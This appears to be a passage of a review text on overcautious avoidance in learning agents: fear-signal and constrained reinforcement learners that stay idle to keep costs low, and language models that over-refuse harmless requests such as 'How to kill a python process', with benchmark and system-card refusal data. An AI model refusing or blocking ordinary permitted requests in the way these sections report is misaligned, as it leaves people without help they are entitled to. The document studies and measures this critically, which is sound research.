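A weight that follows prediction errors can fall only if the agent has experiences to learn from. Suppose an agent with no expectations receives a shock of 1 in a place that is harmless from then on. The agent learns at a rate of 0.5 and updates the running average of its errors at the same rate, starting from 0. The constant is 1, so the weight equals the average. In the table, the push to withdraw is the weight times the expected punishment.

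| | Expected punishment | Weight of fear | Push to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the shock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After one harmless visit | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| After two | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.047 |
| After three | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.016 |

The first harmless visit does not lower the weight, because pleasant and unpleasant surprises count equally. Over later harmless visits, both the weight and the expected punishment fall. But if the agent never goes back, both values for that place stay as they are in the first row.

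Experience elsewhere reduces avoidance only a little. If the average pools errors from the whole environment, the weight can fall while the agent stays in familiar places. With a weight of 0.1, the push to withdraw would be 0.05 instead of 0.25. But the ordinary learner also recorded the shock, and its low estimate of the place hasn't changed. A low estimate alone was enough to keep Prasad's agents off a harmless route most of the time.

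This problem is largely absent from the grid worlds, because early in training the agents often try moves that look worse, slips carry them into places they did not choose, and they have to keep going until they reach the goal. In the jellyfish experiment, people found out whether a shock followed even when they pulled back.

The closest thing to a test is an extra simulation of chronic pain, in which the agent could choose to stay still. The agent often failed to reach the goal with a fixed weight, but learned to reach it with a flexible one. However, staying still kept the agent in pain, so it kept getting evidence that this was a bad choice. A harder test would let it wait somewhere comfortable while the danger elsewhere ended.

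### Handing over to an expert

An agent can get the missing experience if someone else takes it through the situation it would avoid. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SAGE that works this way. SAGE predicts the next few moments and computes fear as a weighted average of the expected harm and its own uncertainty. When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert takes control, and the agent learns from what the expert does. The threshold drops when recent predictions have been poor, so the system, like Mahajan's agent, becomes more cautious after surprises.

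Suppose fear is the average of expected harm and uncertainty. If expected harm is 0.1 and uncertainty is 0.7, fear is 0.4. In familiar traffic, where the threshold is 0.6, the agent keeps driving. If a run of surprises lowers the threshold to 0.3, the expert takes over, even though the expected harm is small. Some of these takeovers will be unnecessary, but the agent still gets data about the unfamiliar scene, which can reduce its uncertainty.

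Hu and colleagues tested the trained system on 100 scenarios from recorded traffic and on versions they made more dangerous. They compared it with a standard learner and FNI-RL, an earlier driving agent with a fear signal.

| Scenarios | Agent | Success | Collisions | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Standard | 71.0% | 21.2% | 9.26 |
| Normal | FNI-RL | 83.8% | 12.4% | 8.87 |
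| Normal | SAGE | 88.4% | 8.8% | 8.79 |
| Dangerous | Standard | 46.8% | 43.8% | 8.38 |
| Dangerous | FNI-RL | 63.8% | 29.0% | 8.07 |
| Dangerous | SAGE | 79.6% | 13.2% | 7.94 |

SAGE drove about 5 percent slower than the standard agent and had far fewer collisions, so its extra caution seems justified. When the experimenters switched it to a new route during training, fear and takeovers rose immediately, then declined as it adapted. In a test with a small ground robot, the expert tended to stop abruptly when an obstacle crossed its path. Over nine rounds of practice, the robot learned to pass behind the obstacle instead, which reduced unnecessary stopping.

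Hu and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated fear can cause unnecessary takeovers, that supervision takes an expert's time, and that the agent may be more conservative early in training. The method also depends on an expert who can handle the feared situation. Such experts were easy to provide in the route experiment because the researchers had trained a separate driver on each route.

### Fear that does not fit the situation

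FNI-RL gives similar states similar amounts of fear. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, object that the same position on the road can be safe if the next car goes straight and dangerous if it is about to turn. A fixed level of fear will be too high in one case or too low in the other, and they note that an overly strict safety boundary lowers the reward an agent can reach. Their driving agent predicts how the surrounding cars will move and computes fear from those predictions. Mild fear adds a penalty to risky actions, while strong fear switches control to an emergency policy that tightens or loosens its limits according to the cars nearby. They report more successful drives and shorter completion times than with existing methods.

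Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, varied how closely a situation had to resemble a known danger to trigger a fear signal. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal along a pavement, and stepping into the street ended the episode without penalty. Before the agent's training, a memory network was given 38 short image sequences showing an approach to the street and 38 that did not. During training, the agent lost points when its last few views resembled the dangerous sequences by more than a set threshold. With a low threshold, even a vague resemblance triggered this fear penalty.

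| Agent | Average steps before the episode ended (maximum 150) | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Threshold of 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Threshold of 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Threshold of 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |

Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to generalized anxiety disorder, in which people may learn to fear irrelevant features of a threat. The two are alike only in behaviour, which would not satisfy Schulz and Scheuber's criteria. The results do not fit the comparison well either. The middle threshold gave the longest episodes, though its lead over the low one is within the variation between runs. The agents earned almost no reward at any threshold, while an earlier method that starts from a known good policy earns 0.77. Low and middle thresholds kept the agent out of the street for longer, but it hardly ever reached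 the goal.

The agent in the last row compared single images instead of sequences and lost about half a point on every step, wherever it went. Its episodes were the shortest because walking into the street was the quickest way to stop the penalties.

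## Robot learners trained under safety limits

In the agents with a fear signal, someone had to guess how heavily danger should count against reward. Many robotics researchers instead state how much harm they will accept and let the training program find the right weight. They call this constrained reinforcement learning. At every step the agent receives a reward and a separate cost, such as 1 point whenever a robot enters a hazard zone. Its task is to

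maximize expected total reward, while keeping expected total cost ≤ d

The limit d also helps identify overcaution. An agent is more cautious than its designers asked for if its cost stays far below d and it earns much less reward than it could within that limit.

### How the limit sets a price on harm

The usual method gives cost a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ. The agent maximizes

reward − λ × (cost − d)

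and the program regularly adjusts the multiplier. *Learning When to Act* (2026) gives a typical rule, which also has an upper cap:

new λ = old λ + step size × (cost − d), but never below 0

Suppose a delivery robot has a cost limit of 10 per trip, a multiplier that starts at 0 and a step size of 0.1. It can cut through a busy workshop (reward 50, cost 40), drive carefully around the edge (reward 40, cost 10) or stay at its dock (reward 0, cost 0). The careful route is the best choice within the limit. The robot starts by cutting through the workshop. Its average cost falls slowly because its network changes only a little with each update.

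| Update | Average cost | Cost above the limit | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 34 | 24 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 26 | 16 | 7.0 |

At a multiplier of 7, the careful route is worth 40 − 7 × 10 = −30 compared with staying at the dock, so the robot stays there. The robot's cost is now 10 below the limit, and each update lowers the multiplier by 1. After four updates, the multiplier is below 4 and the careful route is worthwhile again. *CSPO* (2026) describes a related problem in which small changes in the policy have a large effect on cost, so strong corrections can overshoot and leave the agent swinging back and forth around the limit.

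Strict limits make recovery slower. Cost can exceed the limit by a lot but can't fall below zero, so the multiplier can rise quickly but can't fall by more than the step size times the limit per update. If the limit is zero, it can't fall at all. In *Learning When to Act*, the limit and the step size are both 0.01. Under the update rule, a cost of 1 raises the multiplier by 0.0099 and a cost of 0 lowers it by 0.0001, so it takes 99 updates with a cost of 0 to undo one with a cost of 1.

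With any other limit, this kind of overcaution tends to wear off without help, because staying at the dock lowers the multiplier. The dogs in the shuttle box had no such mechanism. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) starts from a method in which the multiplier follows the estimate of a cost critic, a network that predicts how much future cost an action will lead to. If the critic wrongly predicts a cost of 12 for staying at the dock, the multiplier keeps rising.

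### Why designers make the cost critic pessimistic

Without correction, a cost critic usually errs the other way, by underestimating costs. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. An agent that has to cut its costs picks the action with the lowest estimate, which is often one the critic has underestimated by chance. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. With five such actions, the lowest estimate averages 8.1. The critic then learns the cost of earlier steps from these low estimates, so the error spreads backwards.

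Gao and colleagues ran policies for 1,000 episodes and compared the real costs with the critics' estimates. Two standard methods consistently underestimated the costs. According to Li, Kooij and Spaan, this underestimation is a serious problem for agents that learn from stored experience. They say these agents need less practice in the real world but often break their cost limits.

A common remedy is to train several critics and use a high estimate of safety cost. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest. Suppose three critics estimate the cost of a familiar route at 7, 8 and 9, and the cost of an unfamiliar route at 2, 8 and 14. Both average 8, but with a limit of 10 the highest estimate rules out the unfamiliar route. If that route's true cost is 2, the robot won't find out, because the critics' estimates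 will stay far apart until it drives there. In the paper's tests, the method improved reward in four of five tasks and lowered both cost and reward in the fifth.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) describes a method for agents that learn only from recorded data. Training pushes the estimated safety cost of unfamiliar actions above a threshold, as it does for actions known to be unsafe. This makes sense while the agent can't test actions, but it means the agent can't use these estimates to tell an unfamiliar action from a dangerous one.

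In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent two paths to a goal in a small maze. The short path usually had a low cost, but a guard occasionally appeared and made it very high. The long path had a fixed cost within the safety limit. The agent was risk-averse, meaning it judged each path by the average of its worst outcomes. If a path costs 100 on one trip in twenty and nothing otherwise, its average cost is 5, but the average over the worst tenth of trips is 50. Such an agent should take the long path, but when the guard was rare enough, it took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the long path's cost and exploring too conservatively to correct the estimate.

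Their remedy, ORAC, collects experience with a separate policy that uses optimistic estimates, so it favors actions on which the critics disagree. The policy the agent is learning remains risk-averse. With ORAC, the agent found the long path. Li, Kooij and Spaan point out that ORAC does not keep the agent within the cost limit while it explores. Their own method shortens exploratory steps to keep the expected cost within the limit, but they acknowledge that this fails when the cost estimates are poor, as they often are early in training.

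### Reward lost to pessimism

Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026), in *COP-Q*, compared methods on four navigation tasks in which simulated robots had to reach goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 10 per episode. Two methods with pessimistic cost critics, SACLag-UCB and CAL, ended with almost no cost but earned substantially less reward than the paper's new method, also called COP-Q. COP-Q stayed within the limit too, and in three of the four tasks it earned about as much reward as ORAC.

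Dropping the pessimism would not have been a good solution, because in a separate test with a speed limit, three of four walking robots broke the limit when trained with a method that used a single ordinary cost critic.

COP-Q changes how pessimism about safety affects pessimism about reward. The usual approach takes a low estimate of each separately. But if the critics that rate an action as safer tend to rate it as less rewarding, both low estimates are unlikely to be right at once. COP-Q keeps its full pessimism about safety and adjusts the deduction from reward according to the correlation ρ between the two. When safety and reward have equal weight, that deduction is proportional to

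√(1 − ρ²) + ρ

The correction factor equals 1 when the estimates are uncorrelated. In a test of walking robots, the correlation averaged −0.41 for the humanoid, which gives a factor of 0.50, and −0.05 for the four-legged "ant", which gives 0.95. The correction therefore halves the deduction for the humanoid and barely changes it for the ant. The number of falls in 1,000 test episodes fits this pattern.

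| Method | Hopper (one leg) | Walker (two legs) | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate of each, separate critics | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Low estimate of each, joint critics | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Low estimate of the total only | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

In the top two rows, pessimism did not even keep the humanoid safe. The robot fell in more than 90 percent of episodes, probably because the low estimates slowed learning so much that it still could not walk properly by the end of training.

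The safety score in this test included forward speed as well as staying upright, so it changed at every step. But when Li, Zanger and colleagues scored only whether the robot was upright, COP-Q was no safer than the method with separate critics, and its training became unstable for the hopper and the humanoid. Many real dangers, such as a robot hitting someone, also give only a rare yes-or-no signal.

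### Safe because it does nothing

Low cost can also be a sign that an agent has stopped pursuing its goal. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach a goal and avoid unsafe areas at the lowest possible cost. In one task, the paper's new method had the lowest average cost of six methods, at 62. Two strict methods, Sauté and CPPO, came next at 74 and 97, while an agent with a fixed penalty had a cost of 236. But Pan and colleagues report that Sauté and CPPO often kept costs down by staying in safe but unproductive regions, and so reached the goal far less often.

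The comparison put these methods at a disadvantage. Most of the cost came from the agent's effort at every step, so any movement used up the allowed cost. Pan and colleagues also set the limit at roughly the lowest cost their own method had achieved. They note that strict methods do well when only a few unsafe places carry a cost.

The researchers' own agent could fail in the same way. Its designers specify a minimum probability of reaching the goal, and when they set this to zero for a simulated hopping robot, the robot stood almost still. With settings from 0.1 to 0.7, it reached the goal with a moderately higher penalty. Above 0.7, the penalty rose sharply for little gain.

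### A safe policy ready to take over

An avoidant agent needs a low-risk way to approach what it avoids, just as a patient in exposure therapy approaches a feared thing with a therapist nearby. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes a close machine counterpart called SOOPER. The agent starts with a safe policy that earns little reward, which its designers obtain from a simulator or recorded data. It then learns in the real environment, with the safe policy ready to take over.

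Before each action, the program adds up three things (later costs count for slightly less, which the examples here ignore):

cost so far + predicted cost of this action followed by the safe policy + a charge for uncertainty

If the total is below the limit, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the safe policy acts. Suppose the limit is 10, a car has already used 4, and driving through a gap and then switching to the safe policy is predicted to use 3 more. If the margin for uncertainty is 5, the total is 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 and the safe policy takes over. After more driving nearby has reduced the margin to 2, the total is 9 and the car may drive through.

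On its own, this check could produce the same untested avoidance as a pessimistic critic. To counter this, SOOPER trains the agent between real episodes in a simulation built from the agent's own experience, where it gets a bonus for entering situations that its model predicts poorly. The agent therefore plans routes toward those situations, and the check limits how far it can go.

A practice run ends when the safe policy would have to take over. The agent's final reward is a cautious estimate of what the safe policy would have collected from there, so the agent learns to avoid a takeover only if it can safely do better. Earlier methods set this final reward by hand. If it is too low, the agent could learn to stay well away from anything that might trigger a takeover, which would be a new form of needless avoidance.

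The model records how the car moved and what happened next, whichever policy was driving, so even an interrupted attempt adds evidence. A takeover therefore doesn't distort what the agent learns the way a precaution can distort what a patient learns.

Wendl and colleagues prove two results that hold with high probability. The expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode, and the agent's average shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks toward zero as episodes accumulate. The first result concerns expected cost, so it does not rule out an occasional expensive episode. Both results depend on several assumptions:

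- The safe policy meets the limit in every version of the environment that the agent's initial knowledge leaves open, and from any state it costs no more than the best policy would.
- The model's margin of error contains the truth.
- Small changes in position or action have small effects, within known bounds.
- Random disturbances follow a bell curve.

The third assumption lets the agent learn about a gap by driving near it. Collisions fit this assumption poorly, because a difference of one centimetre can determine whether the car hits something. The version that Wendl and colleagues tested also measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ, so the proofs do not strictly cover it.

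One test of SOOPER used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received commands 60 times a second, with delays in steering and position tracking. The safe policy came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the car ended with roughly twice the safe policy's reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout. This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, though the obstacle course was simple. In five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used in pretraining, SOOPER always stayed within the limit and performed at least as well as every other method that did.

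The method works only as well as the safe policy does. A therapist can usually find a calm dog on a lead, but a robot's designers may not have a policy they can trust from every position the robot might reach.

### When too little caution is the problem

Many constrained learners have the opposite fault and avoid too little. In *Learning When to Act*, simulated controllers chose how long to wait between actions, with a multiplier as their only protection. The final pendulum controllers broke the safety condition at an average rate of 43 percent, though the rate varied enormously between runs. For a simulated drone, the rate was 59 percent. These violations occurred even though the multiplier could rise 99 times faster than it fell.

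Gao and colleagues treat underestimated cost as a main cause of such violations. Their method, MICE, stores states where the agent recently incurred a cost and raises the estimated cost of states that closely resemble them. The program stores states in a compressed form and measures the distance between them. A remembered danger counts fully at a distance of 0, about half as much at 0.03 and 9 percent as much at 0.1. The program also compares the critic's estimates with measured costs and reduces the extra cost when the estimates are too high.

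In eight simulated tasks, MICE broke the limits less than the comparison methods did and generally earned similar or higher reward. Gao and colleagues then replaced the memory with a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15. Reward fell, and a cost of 5 led to more violations than a cost of 3. So adding caution everywhere was not a substitute for adding it near known dangers.

The memory holds only unsafe states from the latest round of training, so an agent that stops encountering a danger could forget it, as the standard agents did in Lipton and colleagues' work.

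### Caution left over from recorded data

Trial and error with a real robot is slow and can be dangerous, so designers often begin with offline training, in which the agent learns only from recorded data. A standard method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers the estimated value of actions the data don't cover. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) notes that the resulting estimates often need recalibrating once the agent starts to act.

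Low value estimates can make an agent worse at what it already does well. Suppose its usual action is worth 10 but has an estimate of 2. If the agent tries an action worth 5 and its estimate for that action rises to 5, it will then prefer the worse action. Cal-QL, a 2023 method, addresses this by calibrating the estimates against the value of a reference policy. If the reference policy earns 8, the estimate for the usual action should not fall below 8, so the worse action no longer looks better.

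Later tests of Cal-QL have had mixed results. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), CQL agents with stronger pessimism lost more performance when they began to act. Cal-QL avoided the drop but improved much more slowly than the paper's own method. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) reports that Cal-QL ended with lower performance than two other methods in simulated movement tasks. It suggests that pessimism kept Cal-QL from making use of the best episodes in the data, and finds that the results depended strongly on the amount of data.

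Other methods change how the agent moves from offline to online training. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) mixes old and new experience so that pessimism fades gradually. WSRL, a more recent method, has the pretrained policy collect some new experience before further training begins.

Leftover pessimism looks more like the avoidance in the earlier cases when agents are trained under a safety limit. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) describes an "inertia" in agents that learn first from recorded data and then by acting. For a long time, their safety cost stays far below the limit while their reward stays low. This happens partly because offline training can raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions and lower their estimated reward, so the agents explore only low-cost areas, and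 partly because the multiplier that weights cost against reward does not suit the new phase.

To address the first problem, the paper proposes re-estimating the value of the agent's current policy before the agent acts, using the same recorded data but the aims of the online phase. This can remove some of the agent's caution before new experience has shown it to be needless, so the method's safety depends on how well the recordings match the environment the robot will enter.

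## How refusal spreads in language models

Language models trained to refuse violent requests sometimes refuse the question "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a program written in Python but contains the word "kill" and the name of an animal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this question in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* to illustrate over-refusal, the rejection of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, quote a real case in which Llama 2, an older model from Meta, replied that it could not explain how to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

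A refusal is passive avoidance, but the harm it prevents would affect other people, and the model learns to refuse without anything bad happening to it.

### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Some of that text is unsafe, so at this stage the model will often answer harmful requests. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further on selected examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with the answer the model should give, and training makes that answer more likely. To teach refusal, developers include harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

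Language models generalize refusal readily. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5 percent of the training examples, yet the model responded safely to about 95 percent of harmful requests. Developers need refusal to generalize because they can't list every harmful request in advance.

When Lu and colleagues repeated this training on three small models, with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, the two larger models came to reject more than 90 percent of harmful requests. But they also came to reject more than 20 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and the two rates rose together during training. In the early and middle stages, the smallest model had about a 10 percent chance of refusing one request that didn't even sound harmful, which was to describe how a hurricane forms.

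### What the tests count as harmless

Two early tests of over-refusal are XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024). XSTest has 250 handwritten harmless requests, checked by experts, along with unsafe requests of similar form. OR-Bench has about 80,000 automatically generated harmless requests in ten categories that models commonly reject. The "harmless" label is debatable for some of them. In one, the user wants help with a website for "debatable content" with a focus on free speech, and a careful person might first ask what the site would contain.

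Al Hasan and Biswas ran both tests and two others on 21 older models with downloadable weights. Another language model sorted the responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. The table shows some of the results on OR-Bench, which also includes a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
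| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all the models, the rates of refusing harmful and harmless requests were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). This is consistent with the finding that the two rates move together during training. Training a model to refuse more can raise both rates, but models also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Airavata distinguishes them poorly, since it refuses often and still gives many unsafe answers.

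Refusal rates also depend on the test. Airavata refused 40.7 percent of harmless requests on OR-Bench but only 1.6 percent on XSTest. The published XSTest rates may be too low, though. They are all multiples of 1/450, and 450 is the number of requests in the whole test, including the unsafe ones. If Al Hasan and Biswas divided by 450 instead of by the 250 harmless requests, the 9.8 percent they give for Llama 2 represents 44 refusals, and the correct rate is 17.6 percent.

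Mentioning a group of people can be enough to trigger a refusal. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user's message about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory. On a test of hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 percent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate of 8.6 percent. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety training data concentrate on the most publicly discussed groups, though they could not check the data. This would also explain why several models protected disabled people less well.

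Newer models refuse far less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives refusal rates for several recent models in seven languages. It counts a request as harmless if its subject is sensitive but answering is appropriate. These requests are meant to be clearly harmless, so the rates can't be compared with those from OR-Bench. "API" means direct access without standing instructions. The consumer site, claude.ai, adds instructions that include safety rules.

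| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled badly, API | Harmful requests handled badly, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.1% | 0.5% |

The site's instructions make every model in the table safer but slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Whether they are worthwhile depends partly on how common harmful requests are. If Fable 5.1 received a million harmless requests on sensitive subjects and 1,000 harmful ones, the instructions would prevent about 49 bad responses and cause 3,400 needless refusals, or about 70 refusals for each bad response prevented. They would then be worthwhile if a bad response did more than 70 times as much damage as a needless refusal, which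 seems plausible for help with violence but less so for a slightly too detailed answer about drugs. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict and that many of the responses it marked as bad discouraged drug use.

### Filters around the model

Those rates leave out the separate classifiers that screen conversations in the released product. With Claude Fable 5, the classifiers caused many more refusals than the model did. The model on its own refused only 0.01 percent of Anthropic's harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its general index, an older model took over on about 8 percent of the tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, found that nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

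Some of this caution is deliberate. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity because the model is more capable, and that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. It counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier wasn't intended to block that use, so blocking a harmless request in a deliberately blocked category doesn't count. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A harmless virology question can therefore still be blocked intentionally.

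### Taking the harm out of a harmful request

To find out what a model learns to refuse, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, used another model, GPT-4o, to remove only the harmful part of the harmful requests in a training set. For example, a request for how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a request for how to get into the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely". They kept only the rewritten requests that GPT-4o answered. They call the remaining text a refusal trigger, a harmless cue that the trained model may have come to associate with refusing.

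GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels. The first changed the wording but kept every detail. The second could drop one detail, which in this example was "legally". The third could drop several, leaving "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment".

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that refused very little to begin with. The training minimized

α × error on harmful requests + (1 − α) × error on harmless requests

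where the correct response is a refusal for the first kind and a helpful answer for the second. With α at 1, harmless examples have no influence. With α at 0.2, they get most of the weight. Xue and colleagues also trained Llama 2, with a method that teaches a model to refuse even after it has begun to agree. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

| Request | Llama 3 before | Llama 3, α = 1 | Llama 3, α = 0.2 | Llama 2 before | Llama 2, α = 0.2 |
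|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Reworded | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| One detail dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Several details dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Training clearly caused most of these refusals. Llama 3 refused nearly everything at every level when it was trained without harmless examples, but when they were included, refusals fell as the requests grew less like the originals. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 250 requests, so the first drop, from 71.4% to 70.6%, amounts to only two requests. The last drop, of 19 points, is much too large to be due to chance.

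The column for Llama 3 with harmless examples looks like a human generalization gradient, but its levels are defined by instructions to GPT-4o rather than by measured distances. The curve may start flat because rewording a sentence changes it less than removing half of its content. An average of 45 percent could also mean that the model always refuses some requests and never refuses others, rather than becoming gradually less likely to refuse each one.

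People in the conditioning experiments learned to expect a shock, whereas supervised training teaches a model to imitate text, so these results could occur without the model expecting harm.

In another of Xue and colleagues' comparisons, refusal also spread further than resemblance to harmful requests can explain. They trained the same version of Llama 3 on harmful requests and a general set of harmless instructions, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model then refused harmless requests.

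| Harmless requests | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 5% | 57% | 7% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Database queries | 1% | 99% | 2% |
| Counterparts of harmful requests | 10% | 96% | 67% |
| Hard cases from OR-Bench | 17% | 99.9% | 98% |

After supervised training, the model refused almost all of the arithmetic problems, even though they have very little in common with burglary. This looks more like a general habit of refusing than a gradient. Reinforcement learning barely changed how the model handled ordinary requests, and nearly all the extra refusals were of requests that resembled harmful ones. One likely reason is that this method penalizes the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Both methods also made the model less likely to comply with harmful requests. On one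 set, compliance fell from 86 percent to 1 percent after supervised training and to 8 percent after reinforcement learning.

Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify an answer that apologizes and then helps.

In Llama 2's internal activity, the everyday questions that the model refused were closer to the refusal triggers than the ones it answered. This fits the explanation that closeness to the triggers causes refusals, but doesn't show that it does.

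### How harmful examples pull harmless ones along

Models may still refuse borderline requests like the Python question even after developers train them on helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ask why in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*.

Chen and colleagues explain the spread of refusal by looking at updates, the small changes that each training example makes to the numbers in the network. In Llama 2, updates from different harmful examples resembled one another and lay mostly along a few shared directions, while updates from ordinary harmless examples were more scattered. The harmful examples' updates were also more like the update that would teach the model to refuse a borderline request than the one that would teach it to answer helpfully. Learning to refuse a request about killing a person therefore moves the network partly toward refusing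 the Python question.

They measure the effect with a refusal preference margin, which is the log probability of a refusal minus the log probability of a helpful answer:

m = log p(refusal | request) − log p(helpful answer | request)

If m is above zero, the refusal is the more likely of the two. After one small update from harmful examples, the margin changes by approximately

change in m ≈ η × (A + R)

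Here η is the step size. A measures how much more closely the harmful update matches the refusal update than the helpful one along the shared directions, and R measures the same along all other directions. Chen and colleagues prove that if A is larger than the absolute value of R, a small enough update raises the margin.

For example, suppose a network has only two adjustable numbers, the first number is the shared direction, and the average harmful update is (1, 0.1). For the Python question, the update toward refusal is (0.8, 0.3) and the update toward a helpful answer is (0.1, 0.5). The difference is (0.7, −0.2), so A = 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and R = −0.2 × 0.1 = −0.02. With a step size of 0.1, the margin rises by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.02) = 0.068. If the refusal starts with a probability of 2 percent and the helpful answer with 8 percent, the margin starts at log(0.02/0.08) = −1.39. If every update raised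 the margin by the same amount, the refusal would become more likely than the helpful answer after 21 updates.

The proof covers only the updates from harmful examples, which make refusal more likely. Training on helpful answers to borderline requests has the opposite effect, and the net effect depends on how many of these answers there are and how much weight they get. The proof therefore doesn't show that training must increase refusal overall.

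In a related account by Lu and colleagues, training on one request changes the response to another in proportion to a measure of their similarity. This measure plays much the same role as G in the model that Norbury and colleagues fitted to people's choices, where G is the fraction of an outcome that carries over to a neighbouring shape. Harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes stayed highly similar by this measure throughout fine-tuning, so refusal kept spreading to the harmless ones. However, the requests came from XSTest, whose makers chose similar wording for both kinds, so the similarity is partly a result of the test's design.

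Chen and colleagues also plotted how Llama 2 represents harmful and borderline requests, layer by layer. The two kinds of request formed distinguishable groups at layer 13 of 32, but the groups overlapped more and more in deeper layers. This bears on whether the bitten woman mistakes the labrador for the shepherd or recognizes it and expects a bite anyway. If the plots are a good guide, the network registers a difference between the two kinds of request, but the difference becomes less distinct before the network produces an answer. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into two, though, so groups that overlap in the plots may still be separate in the network.

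### Whether refusal hides its own evidence

The dogs in the shuttle box could not learn that the shock was gone because they never stayed to find out. Supervised training can avoid this problem, because training on a helpful answer to the Python question makes that answer more likely even if the model would almost never have written it. But the trainer has to know which harmless requests the model refuses, and it is hard to think of all of them.

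In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so refusal can hide the alternative. Suppose it answers a certain harmless request helpfully once in 1,000 tries, and training samples 16 answers at a time. The chance that at least one is helpful is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ = 0.016

or 1.6 percent. The other 98.4 percent of the time, all 16 answers are refusals. If they all get the same low score and the training method compares each answer with the average for that request, it has no reason to prefer one over another. It would take 693 tries to have an even chance of seeing one helpful answer.

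| Chance that one answer is helpful | Chance of at least one helpful answer in 16 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 20% | 97% |

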